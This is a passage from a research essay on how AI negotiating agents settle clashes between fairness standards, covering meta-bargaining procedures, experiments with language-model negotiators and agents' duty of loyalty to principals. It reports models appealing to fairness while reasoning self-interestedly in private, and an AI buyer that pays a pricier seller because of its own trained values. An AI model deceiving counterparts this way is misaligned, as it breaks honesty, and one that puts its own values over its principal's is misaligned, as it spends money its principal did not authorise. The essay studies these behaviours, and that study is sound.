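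The table uses a discount factor of 0.96, as Stastny and colleagues did in most of their experiments. The last column shows the loss if the partner never switches, in which case the agents match with probability p.

| Switching probability p | Chance of matching per round | Value lost, both adapt | Value lost, fixed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
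| 0.9 | 18% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 4.0% |

An agent that always switches to its partner's standard does best against a fixed partner and worst against a copy of itself. Switching half the time is the safe choice because it gives a 50% chance of a match whatever the other agent does. Random resampling in amTFT(W) has the same effect when both agents' lists contain the same two standards.

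Agents take longer to find a matching standard when they have more standards to choose from. If both choose at random from the same four standards, with equal probability, they match in a quarter of rounds and lose 14.3% of the value. With ten standards, they lose 29.4%. Two agents that have two standards each but share only one also match in a quarter of rounds.

Each agent also has a reason not to switch. If B switches half the time in the concert game, A's own switching probability affects where they meet but not how soon. An A that never switches always ends up at Bach and earns 4 per round from then on, while an A that switches half the time ends up there half the time and averages 3.

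If both agents hold out for this reason, they lose most of the benefit of flexibility. With the same discount factor, the concert game has an equilibrium in which each agent chooses its less preferred concert in only 3.8% of rounds until they meet. At that rate, holding out and giving way are equally good for each agent. The agents need about 14 rounds to meet, and the delay reduces the value of the game to about 2 per round for A and 1 for B. Each agent could have got as much by giving way permanently from the start if the other had held out. In other equilibria the agents meet sooner, but one of them always gives way.

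### Moving part of the way

Hours are divisible, so the agents can also avoid a swap by making smaller moves. Suppose each moves a fraction λ of the way towards the division its partner proposed. The Nash and egalitarian claims initially exceed the total by 16.7 hours, and each joint move multiplies this excess by 1 − 2λ. A full swap (λ = 1) turns the excess into a shortfall of the same size. At λ = 0.5 the agents agree after one move, with 41.7 hours for A and 58.3 for B. If λ is between 0 and 0.5, the excess shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agents need to round their claims down at the end.

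Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) developed a gradual procedure of this kind in *Bargaining via Weber's law*. Weber's law states that people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain fraction of what they started with. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan assume that a negotiator will likewise accept a loss of up to a fraction k of the gain it proposed for itself. Each side keeps answering with the best proposal for itself that the other will accept, and the proposals converge. If both agents tolerate a 15% loss when they divide the computing hours, each ends up asking for 54.1 hours but would accept 45.9. They can secure 45.9 hours each and bargain over the remaining 8.1 in the same way.

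For very small tolerances, this procedure leads to a version of the Nash solution that gives more weight to the less tolerant side. If B's tolerance is twice A's, A gets two thirds of the hours. Gradual moves therefore prevent the swap but still reward the agent that concedes less. They are also impossible in a single round of the concert game, where the only options are Bach and Stravinsky.

### Rules for who yields

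A rule for which agent yields can end a clash after one round, or prevent it if the agents apply the rule from the start. For example, the agent that made the first offer could yield, or the agents could take turns yielding. The rule works only if both developers have adopted it and both agents can observe whatever it depends on.

Some rules look neutral but favour a particular standard. Suppose A and B must choose between the Nash division, with gains of 50 and 25, and the egalitarian one, with 33.3 each. Three plausible rules compare what the agents would lose or keep by yielding:

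| Who yields | A's figure | B's figure | Agent that yields | Deal the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that loses less | 16.7 | 8.3 | B | larger sum of gains |
| The agent that loses the smaller share of its gain | 33% | 25% | B | larger product of gains |
| The agent that has more left afterwards | 33.3 | 25 | A | larger minimum gain |

The last column holds for any two efficient deals, so these rules are the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian standards in another form. The Nash rule has a long history in economics. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan mention that Zeuthen, and later Harsanyi, studied a sequence of mutual compromises that leads to the Nash solution.

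Developers could also agree on a shared ranking of standards. Both agents would then move to the highest-ranked standard on both their lists, without randomness or assigned roles. But A's and B's principals would rank the four standards in opposite orders, so developers might find it easier to agree before they know which role their agents will play. A developer that expects its agents to be in A's and B's positions equally often would gain an average of 50 under the utilitarian standard, 38.9 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 37.5 under Nash and 33.3 under the egalitarian standard. Two such developers would prefer the same ranking, provided that each can measure its gains in both roles on one scale.

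The agents could instead announce their standards before they bargain, as in the 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues. This requires a communication channel, honest lists of standards and a common vocabulary. Two developers who both write "egalitarian" may still disagree if one wants to equalise gains in dollars and the other wants to equalise hours.

If the lists share more than one standard, the agents also need to make a random choice that both can see. If each picked privately at random between two shared standards, they would disagree half the time. Instead, each agent can send a 0 or a 1 at the same moment. If the numbers match, they use the standard agent A prefers, and otherwise the one agent B prefers. Neither agent can bias the result as long as the other chooses its number at random.

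Finally, developers could agree on a higher-order norm for resolving disagreements about norms. Such norms can clash in the same two ways as fairness standards. Suppose A's developer chooses the rule that the agent with the smaller proportional loss yields, and B's developer chooses the rule that the agent with more left yields. A expects B to yield and B expects A to, so neither does. If the developers had chosen each other's rules, both agents would yield and they would swap standards again. A further rule could settle which of these two applies, but only if the developers agreed on it.

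### Letting a procedure decide

In meta-bargaining, each party brings its own bargaining solution, and a procedure resolves the differences between these solutions. The agents do not have to guess each other's next move or give up their own standards. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit van Damme with introducing this approach.

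In the procedure from van Damme (1986), *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, each agent declares a rule. As long as the resulting claims conflict, the procedure removes every deal that would give either agent more than it claimed, and the agents apply their rules again to the remaining deals.

Suppose A declares the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule. In hours, the first four rounds are:

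| Round | Most A can get | Most B can get | A's claim | B's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 50 | 52.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 50 | 51.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 51.3 | 50 | 50.6 | 50 |

A's rule depends on the most each agent could get. The first cut lowers A's maximum from 100 to 55.6 hours and B's from 80 to 50. Since A's maximum falls by the larger proportion, its claim drops. After claiming a hours, A next claims 100a/(a + 50), so its claims approach 50. B's claim stays at 50 because the Nash solution, the even division, is always among the remaining deals, and removing other deals does not change it.

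If B wants as many hours as possible, it should therefore declare the Nash rule. B would get 44.4 hours if both agents declared Kalai–Smorodinsky, and it can raise this to 50 by switching to Nash. Once B has declared Nash, the most A can get is also 50 hours, which it gets by declaring Nash too.

Van Damme proved that, within a certain class of rules, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Other rules can be equilibria in particular problems. For example, if an hour were worth the same to both agents and each could use all 100 hours, they would get 50 each by both declaring Kalai–Smorodinsky, and neither could gain by declaring another rule in the class.

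### Why the egalitarian standard is excluded

Van Damme's class contains only rules that are efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive. Under a risk-sensitive rule, an agent does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Kıbrıs explains that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both risk sensitive. Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian standards, so the theorem does not cover the clash between a Nash-following A and an egalitarian B.

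The procedure fails if we apply it to that clash anyway. A claims 50 hours and B claims 66.7. Removing the deals that give either agent more than its claim leaves both the Nash and the egalitarian divisions available. Each rule still selects the same division, so the claims are the same in every later round. Two rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives will always reach this deadlock if their claims conflict. Within van Damme's class, only the Nash solution satisfies independence, so no other rule there can keep its claim unchanged in this way.

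An egalitarian B would also prevail over a Kalai–Smorodinsky A. A's claims would fall from 55.6 hours to 45.5, then to 40.5, and approach 33.3, while B's stayed at 66.7. If agents could declare any of the four standards and a deadlock counted as no deal, both declaring Nash would be an equilibrium, and so would both declaring egalitarian. A would prefer the first and B the second, so their original disagreement would remain.

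*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the restriction on rules by letting agents declare any bargaining solution. Its procedure works for any number of players and still supports the Nash solution. This is a stronger argument for Nash as a common standard, but it still assumes that agents choose their declarations for advantage. An agent whose principal has told it to be egalitarian may declare the egalitarian standard even when another declaration would give it a higher payoff.

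### Waste in the procedure

Agents that declare their standards sincerely can also leave hours unused under van Damme's procedure. In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that the procedure's outcome is not always efficient and proposes a modified version that reaches the same conclusions and has additional desirable properties.

In the computing example, if A declares Nash and B declares Kalai–Smorodinsky, they claim 50 and 44.4 hours. These claims are compatible, so each agent gets what it asked for and 5.6 hours go unused. A self-interested B would have declared Nash and used those hours. The waste therefore affects agents that apply a standard on principle even when it gives them less.

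One remedy is for the agents to keep the hours they have already claimed and bargain again over the rest. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose an iterative procedure that improves the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches the Pareto frontier. A simple version guarantees each agent the smaller of the two shares that the declared standards give it, then reapplies both standards to what is left.

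With the Nash and egalitarian standards, the procedure first secures 33.3 hours for A and 50 for B. Of the remaining 16.7 hours, the next stage secures another 5.6 for A and 8.3 for B. Each stage leaves a sixth of the hours it started with, and the totals approach 40 for A and 60 for B. The result is the same whichever agent holds which standard, so the procedure resolves both the original clash and the swap.

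This version is easy to exploit, however. If A declared the utilitarian standard against an egalitarian B, A would secure 33.3 hours in the first stage and B would secure none. B would get nothing in later stages either, because the utilitarian standard assigns all the remaining hours to A, so A would end up with all 100. The developers would need to limit which standards their agents could declare, or use a procedure in which agents don't benefit from declaring an extreme standard.

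### Choosing the procedure

The choice of procedure can determine which standard prevails. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* compares van Damme's mechanism with one by Chun. Under each, only one bargaining solution is an equilibrium in every problem. The paper also modifies Chun's mechanism so that the only such solution is the egalitarian one. Kıbrıs mentions a 1984 procedure by Moulin that leads self-interested players to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Marco-Gil and colleagues propose a procedure based on concessions and show that it leads to the Nash solution when the two agents hold a particular pair of egalitarian criteria.

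A principal who knows which standard each procedure favours can therefore object to the procedure for the same reasons as to the standard. Developers may still find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a division, especially if they choose it before they know what their agents will bargain over. Each step must also bind both agents. If A could still demand 55.6 hours after the procedure had ruled that out, B would have no reason to accept cuts to its own options. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan criticise several earlier step-by-step schemes for relying on an outside arbiter to enforce the steps.

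### People choosing between rules

Experiments with people suggest that a procedure can steer players towards a particular division rule, and that players can sometimes settle on one without such help. *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009) compares three rules for problems like bankruptcy, where the claims add up to more than there is to divide. The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed. Constrained equal losses takes the same amount off each claim, except that nobody ends up below zero. If two creditors claim 100 and 50 and there is 90 to divide, these rules give 60/30, 45/45 and 70/20.

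In each of the first three games, the only equilibrium division matched one of the rules, and participants easily converged on it. In a fourth game, any pair of matching choices was an equilibrium, so players could rely only on what they expected others to choose. They overwhelmingly settled on the proportional rule.

This is encouraging for adaptive agents, because many players found a common rule even though the game favoured none. But the rule that stands out may depend on how the developers describe the problem. If each agent's claim is the most it can use (100 and 80 hours), the proportional rule gives 55.6/44.4, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Nydegger and Owen's pairs, who were simply dividing a dollar, split it equally despite a cap on one player's share. So two agents that both look for the obvious standard could still clash if one treats the usable maximum as a claim and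 the other ignores it.

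## How language-model negotiators adjust to a counterpart

A language model that negotiates for a company reads a description of the problem and its partner's messages, then writes the next offer. It usually has no welfare function or list of standards. Its weights stay fixed, so it can adjust to a partner only within the conversation. Experiments with tens of thousands of such negotiations show that models change their offers in response to a partner. It is much less clear that they adopt the partner's fairness standard, because other kinds of adjustment can lead to the same offers.

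### Conceding, accommodating and following a standard

Suppose A opens with its Nash claim of 50 hours, an egalitarian B asks for 66.7, and A lowers its claim to 33.3. A may have conceded because B refused, regardless of B's reasons. It may have accommodated B by working out what B wants and offering more of it. Or it may have recognised B's fairness standard and applied it.

A utilitarian B helps to show whether A is following B's standard or merely accommodating B, because B would benefit from more hours but its standard gives all 100 to A. A should claim all 100 if it follows the standard, but will claim less if it is merely accommodating B, since B gains from every hour that A leaves.

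A selfish A would also claim all 100 hours, so the test needs a second partner. Let A negotiate several times with either a utilitarian or an egalitarian B, and then decide alone how to divide the next 100 hours. B has to accept the result. For an A that starts from the Nash solution, the predicted claims are:

| What drives A's claim | After a utilitarian B | After an egalitarian B |
|---|---|---|
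| Its own gain | 100 | 100 |
| Pressure from refusals | 50 | 50 |
| B's interests | below 50 | below 50 |
| B's standard | 100 | 33.3 |

Without the threat of refusal, a selfish A has no reason to give an egalitarian B anything, and an A that concedes only under pressure returns to 50. Only an A that follows B's standard makes a claim that depends on which B it met.

### Knowing what the partner wants

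The most detailed evidence on accommodation comes from a Salesforce experiment in which language models negotiated the purchase of a car (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*). The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery time, trade-in value, model and warranty. Each negotiation used new random weights for how much each side cared about each term. Utility ranged from 0 for the worst feasible contract to 1 for the best.

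In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The prompt told these agents to use it for their own gain, by demanding something in return for each concession and leaving the partner just enough to accept. Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
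|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two, so it is safer to conclude that the information did not help the seller than that it hurt the seller. The result was similar in a replication with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

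The utilities in the table leave out failed negotiations. If we count a failure as 0 for both sides, their utilities add up to 0.95 when neither side has the information, 0.87 when only the seller does, and 0.99 when both do. Informing only the seller lowered their combined utility because more negotiations failed.

The models had noticed the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and checked them against the partner's five most important terms. By the middle of the negotiation, accuracy for informed buyers exceeded 0.7. One buyer listed the seller's top three priorities before either side had made an offer. Informed agents had the list in their prompt, so their accuracy is not surprising, but agents without it also did better than chance.

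To see what the agents did with these beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities for each new offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

The first, c, measures concession towards the partner. It covers every term f that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the partner. Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer on that term, and d_f is +1 if the agent believes the partner wants more of it and −1 if the agent believes the partner wants less. The second, g, measures the agent's own gain. It averages the changes in the agent's K most important terms, counting a change as positive if it moves in the direction the agent prefers. The sign of the agent's utility weight θ_k gives that direction.

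Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. The seller lowers the price by 0.1 of the possible range and brings delivery forward by 0.2, so c is 0.3. The seller's own two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value. If it also cuts the trade-in value by 0.3, g is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, which means the seller has given the buyer something and got more in return. If it leaves the trade-in value unchanged, g is −0.05.

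When agents moved towards their partner, they typically gained almost nothing or lost on that turn. When only one side had the information, it tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen3-235B sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides were accommodating. The general instructions may have contributed, since they told every agent that making a deal was important and, in later rounds, pressed it to converge.

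A positive c indicates accommodation, and a negative g indicates that the agent gave ground on its own priorities. Neither measure can be used to tell whether an agent has adopted its partner's standard. If A raised its claim from 50 hours to 100 because B was utilitarian, A would have a c of 0 and a positive g, just as a selfish A would.

The final contracts do not suggest a shared standard either. Each utility is a fraction of the best that side could get, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give the buyer and seller equal utilities, but buyers did much better in every condition. In a second experiment, informing both sides made the deals more efficient, reducing their average distance to the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, but barely changed their distance to the Nash solution, which went from 0.240 to 0.228.

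In 123 sedan sales, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price. A model could therefore end up near an egalitarian B's demand of 66.7 hours because B mentioned that number first.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring agents to name a term to give up and a term to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20% and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller undid this proposal by offering accessories in exchange for a $5,000 trade-in, though each trade was sensible on its own.

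### Scripted partners and partners from other developers

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell which one caused the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by using a program as the partner. The program bargains over a single price and has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Each new offer moves part of the way from its last price to its limit. For example, if a seller with a limit of 50 last asked for 80 and moves a fifth of the way, it asks for 74. The size of the step depends on the program's urgency and stance and on how much the model has conceded.

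Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations against six versions of this program. Twelve of them closed at least 95% of the possible deals. These twelve averaged between 52% and 69% of the available surplus, compared with the 50% they would have got by settling halfway between the two limits, so language models do not always give in to their partners.

However, the models adapted little to the version of the program they faced. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening high and holding firm or opening high and then conceding, and no model changed its style from one version to another.

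The models did respond to tone. All 13 got less of the surplus in versions where the program's messages revealed its stance, even though this information should have helped them. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

The models also reported their beliefs about the program after each round. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues then gave some models the correct Bayesian probabilities. This closed 18% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best policy the researchers could compute, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Revealing the program's actual type closed another 53% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and the rest for Opus 4.7. The small effect of the probabilities could mean that the models' own guesses were already about as useful, or that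 the models could not act on probabilities.

Under either reading, putting a posterior over fairness standards in a model's prompt is unlikely to help much. It may work better to have a separate program turn the probabilities into a claim and let the model write the message. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* similarly suggests combining language models with Bayesian tools.

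The partner can still make a large difference to the outcome. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knows the level of demand. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 38% of the surplus against another GPT-5.2, 43% against Gemini 3 Pro and 66% against Qwen3-Max. These figures do not show that GPT-5.2 adjusted to its partners, because Qwen3-Max may concede a lot to any buyer. It also kept only 21% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 3 Pro.

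### Offers after a refusal

Concession is easier to observe in repeated ultimatum games. In Yadav, Lan and colleagues' *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a proposer and a responder divided $10. The proposer could make a new offer after each refusal, for up to five rounds, and both got nothing if the responder never accepted. The prompts told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. The experiment covered six models and 2,700 games.

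Two fair agents always reached agreement, almost always on the first offer. Two greedy agents agreed in 93.7% of games. Under Yadav and colleagues' benchmarks, a greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money and a greedy responder should accept no less than 60%. No division satisfies both, so whenever two greedy agents agreed, at least one accepted less than its assigned attitude implied. Neither agent had a fairness standard for the other to adopt, so this is a fairly clear case of conceding.

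The main score for proposers in this experiment uses only their first offer, but the whole sequence of offers would be more informative. An A that concedes in steps of five hours would claim 50, 45, 40, 35 and then 30, which an egalitarian B would accept. An A that recognised B's standard could go straight from 50 to 33.3. Testing A against a partner that refuses any claim above 30 hours but has no fairness standard would help confirm the difference, because an A that concedes in steps would treat both partners the same way.

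Earlier models sometimes failed to respond to a partner's behaviour at all. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested this in repeated trust games, where one player sends money that is multiplied before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. ChatGPT-4 and Bard did not adapt to their partners over the rounds. Claude did, but not in a variant with more uncertainty. These models are now several generations old.

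An agent can respond to a partner's generosity without judging the partner. In trust games simulated by Guan, He and colleagues (2025) for *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash returned more money when they had received more. But the fraction they returned fluctuated without a clear trend, so returning a roughly constant fraction could explain most of the pattern.

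### The standards that models start from

To detect a change of standard, an experimenter needs to know where the model started. In negotiations over money, models tend towards an even split. The theoretical benchmark in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives more of the surplus to the more patient side. When the seller was much more patient, the benchmark gave the buyer 13%, but model buyers got 40%, about three quarters of the way from the benchmark to an even split. When the buyer was much more patient, the benchmark gave the buyer 91%, but model buyers got 71%, about halfway to an even split.

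An even split does not show which fairness standard a model follows. In this game, the payment transfers profit one for one between the two sides, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions therefore all give equal profits, while under the utilitarian standard all divisions of the largest total are equally good. The single-price game with the scripted partner has the same limitation.

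In AgenticPay, the benchmark in *From Chats to Markets*, models negotiate a price together with terms such as delivery speed. Across 160 tasks, the five models' deals captured on average only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain. GPT-5.4 reached the Pareto frontier in 14.5% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so more often, but the two were about equally likely to reach a frontier deal that was also fairly even.

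AgenticPay's main score also rewards an even split. Its quality term is four times the product of the two sides' shares of the largest possible joint gain, so a fully efficient deal scores 1 on that term if the sides split the gain evenly and 0.75 if they split it 75/25. A model that accepted a partner's principled argument for an uneven split would lose points.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people, two language models and Bayesian agents written for the game, in which groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. In all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed between 42% and 45%, and the Bayesian agents between 74% and 80%.

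People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, much like a B that splits the hours equally regardless of their value. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. These generous offers worked because copies of the same model accepted them. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the results show how the models start out but not how they would treat an unfamiliar partner.

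Models seem to start elsewhere when they divide goods for other people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest allocation in problems that researchers had earlier given to people. Here is one of their illustrations, with three goods and two people:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to first person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
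| Value to second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The egalitarian standard gives good 1 to the first person and the rest to the second, for utilities of 45 and 65. The utilitarian and Nash standards both give the first person everything except good 2, which goes to the second, for utilities of 80 and 40. A third allocation makes the two people equal, at 35 each, but only by discarding good 2.

In the earlier research, people often chose the most equal outcome, but the models rarely did when they had to propose an allocation themselves. They more often chose allocations in which nobody would rather have someone else's goods, and they tended to maximise total value unless the prompt asked for fairness. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equality when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a list of allocations to choose from. A model's apparent standard can therefore depend on whether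 it has to work out a division or only pick one. In a negotiation, A might give a more egalitarian answer if B presents three complete deals than if B asks for a proposal.

These results may not carry over to bargaining, where the model has a stake in the outcome. All four models' choices shifted when the prompt made the model one of the recipients, while people's choices did not change significantly.

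The disk game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* does give the model a stake. The players occupy different positions on a board, and GPT-oss-120B's choices most closely matched a rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. Paired with recorded human choices, it averaged 28.5 points and its human partners averaged 32.0. A prompt to be greedy changed these averages only slightly, to 27.3 and 31.5, and more reasoning did not improve them. The nearest-player rule uses the board's layout and ignores each player's total gain, so it is not a version of any of the four standards.

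A's prior for a language-model partner should therefore depend on the model, the kind of problem, and how the prompt presents that problem.

### Testing whether a model adopts its partner's standard

None of these experiments paired a model with a partner that followed a fixed bargaining solution from one problem to the next:

| Study | Models | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cosentino and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 | the same model |
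| Zhang and colleagues | 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 | a program with a fixed concession rule |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | the same model or another of the nine |
| *From Chats to Markets* | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B | the same model |
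| Yadav and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, two Llama models, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | the same model with an assigned attitude |
| *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | two copies of the same model |
| *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* | GPT-oss-20B and 120B in the disk game | recorded human choices |
| Hosseini and Khanna | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | none |

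The newest negotiators here are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger models, which may adapt better.

The fair responders in the repeated ultimatum game come close to having a fixed standard, but an even split of $10 satisfies every standard that treats the two sides alike. The scripted partner is a better starting point. A researcher could replace its concession rule with a fairness standard.

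1. In each problem, the program calculates its share under one standard and claims it. The model sees the whole problem, including what an hour is worth to each side, so that it does not have to infer utilities as well.
2. The model negotiates with this partner over perhaps ten problems with different totals, values, limits and outside options.
3. The model then divides the hours alone in two new problems, and the partner has to accept.
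4. The researcher compares the model's claims with what each standard would give it.

The two final problems could be the original computing example and a version in which an hour is worth 2 to B instead of 0.5. As shown in the first section, this change does not affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions, but the utilitarian division becomes 20/80 and the egalitarian one 66.7/33.3.

An accommodating model would presumably leave B more hours when B values them more. After dealing with an egalitarian B, a model that follows B's standard instead doubles its own claim. These two problems must not appear among the first ten, or the model could repeat a number it had already seen.

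The experiment also needs a control partner that makes the same demands, shuffled across the problems so that they no longer fit any fairness standard. If the model makes the same final claims after bargaining with this partner as with the principled one, it has responded to the demands without recognising the principle behind them.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that models sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was self-interested. Tests should therefore separate the partner's words from its offers by using three versions of the partner: one that only states numbers, one that explains its standard, and one that announces the Nash solution but demands the share it would get under the egalitarian solution. A model that adapts only when the partner explains its standard has shown that it can apply a stated rule, but not that it can infer one from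 offers.

Partial adaptation would be harder to detect. A model that moved only a quarter of the way from its Nash claim to the egalitarian one would lower its claim by 4.2 hours. If its claims have a standard deviation of 10 hours, the researcher needs about 46 final decisions after each kind of partner before the difference is twice its standard error.

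## Whether to adopt a counterpart's standard on a principal's behalf

Suppose A has worked out that B is egalitarian and wants 66.7 of the 100 hours. A can accept and get 33.3 hours for certain, or insist on the Nash split and get 50 hours if B gives in and nothing if B does not. Part of this choice is arithmetic, but the hours belong to A's principal, so A also has to know whether it may give any of them up.

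### The principal's threshold

If B gives in with probability q, insisting yields 50q hours on average. Accepting yields 33.3 hours, so it is the better choice when q is below two thirds.

That threshold assumes the principal values every hour equally. If the first hours matter most, so that the principal's utility is √x for x hours, the threshold rises to √33.3/√50, or 0.82. A may also estimate q poorly, and because language models tend to concede, one could give way even when q is well above the threshold.

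An outside option changes the threshold only if B does not know about it. Suppose A can get 20 hours elsewhere. If B does not know this, insisting brings an expected 50q + 20(1 − q) hours, and the threshold falls to 0.44. If B knows, both standards take the option into account. A's Nash claim rises to 60 hours and B's egalitarian offer to 46.7, so the threshold stays at two thirds. With a sincere egalitarian, A should usually reveal the option, which secures 46.7 hours. Hiding it and insisting on 50 is better only if q is above 0.89.

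Future dealings can greatly change how likely B must be to give in before A should insist on its own standard. Suppose A and B will divide 100 hours n times, and the first negotiation shows whether B ever gives in. A can insist once and, if B refuses, accept B's split from then on. A loses 33.3 hours if B is stubborn and gains 16.7 hours in every negotiation if B is not, so A should insist if the chance that B gives in is above 2/(n + 2). For ten negotiations, this threshold is one in six. However, if a failed negotiation would end the relationship, the threshold goes back to two thirds. If B would give in once and then stop dealing with A, A would always lose by insisting when it could otherwise expect two or more deals.

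### Loyalty to the principal

The argument for holding out is that A has no right to give away its principal's hours without permission. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out US common law on people who act for others, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply this duty to software. In their example, an AI agent must buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers offering identical ones. It buys from the more expensive seller because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. The buyer gets a phonograph within budget, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

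A would do much the same if its developer had trained it to prefer equal gains and it accepted 33.3 hours when B would have agreed to 50. Its principal would have lost 16.7 hours because of the developer's view of fairness. On a related point, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

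Lawyers usually worry about agents who enrich themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing self-interest is limited, though growing. In bargaining, an AI agent may be more likely to breach its duty by being generous with the principal's share than by enriching itself.

If q is below the threshold, accepting B's split is the best A can do for its principal, so a loyal agent will accept it even if it has no view about equality. An agent breaches its duty of loyalty if it gives way when B would probably have yielded and the principal has shown no wish to be generous. Some principals do want to be generous. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one participant wanted to seem nice to coworkers and "not a haggler". An agent acts with authority when it reasonably believes its principal wants the action,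 so an agent with that instruction could accept less.

These duties do not yet bind software as they bind people. Riedl and Desai point out that a program faces no financial or criminal penalties, and they consider it unresolved whether the company that trained or deployed it would be liable. For now, the law is more useful as a guide to designing these agents than as a constraint on them.

Loyalty to a principal doesn't permit deceit either. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, quoted in *Authenticity in Negotiations* (2024), a lawyer who negotiates should seek a result that favours the client while dealing honestly with others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly states that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation "but without representing their interests".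 *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasises that agency law also protects third parties, mainly through rules about what they know of the agent and its principal. Those rules help B find out whom it is dealing with and whether A can bind its principal, but they don't entitle B to a fair share.

### The case for meeting partway

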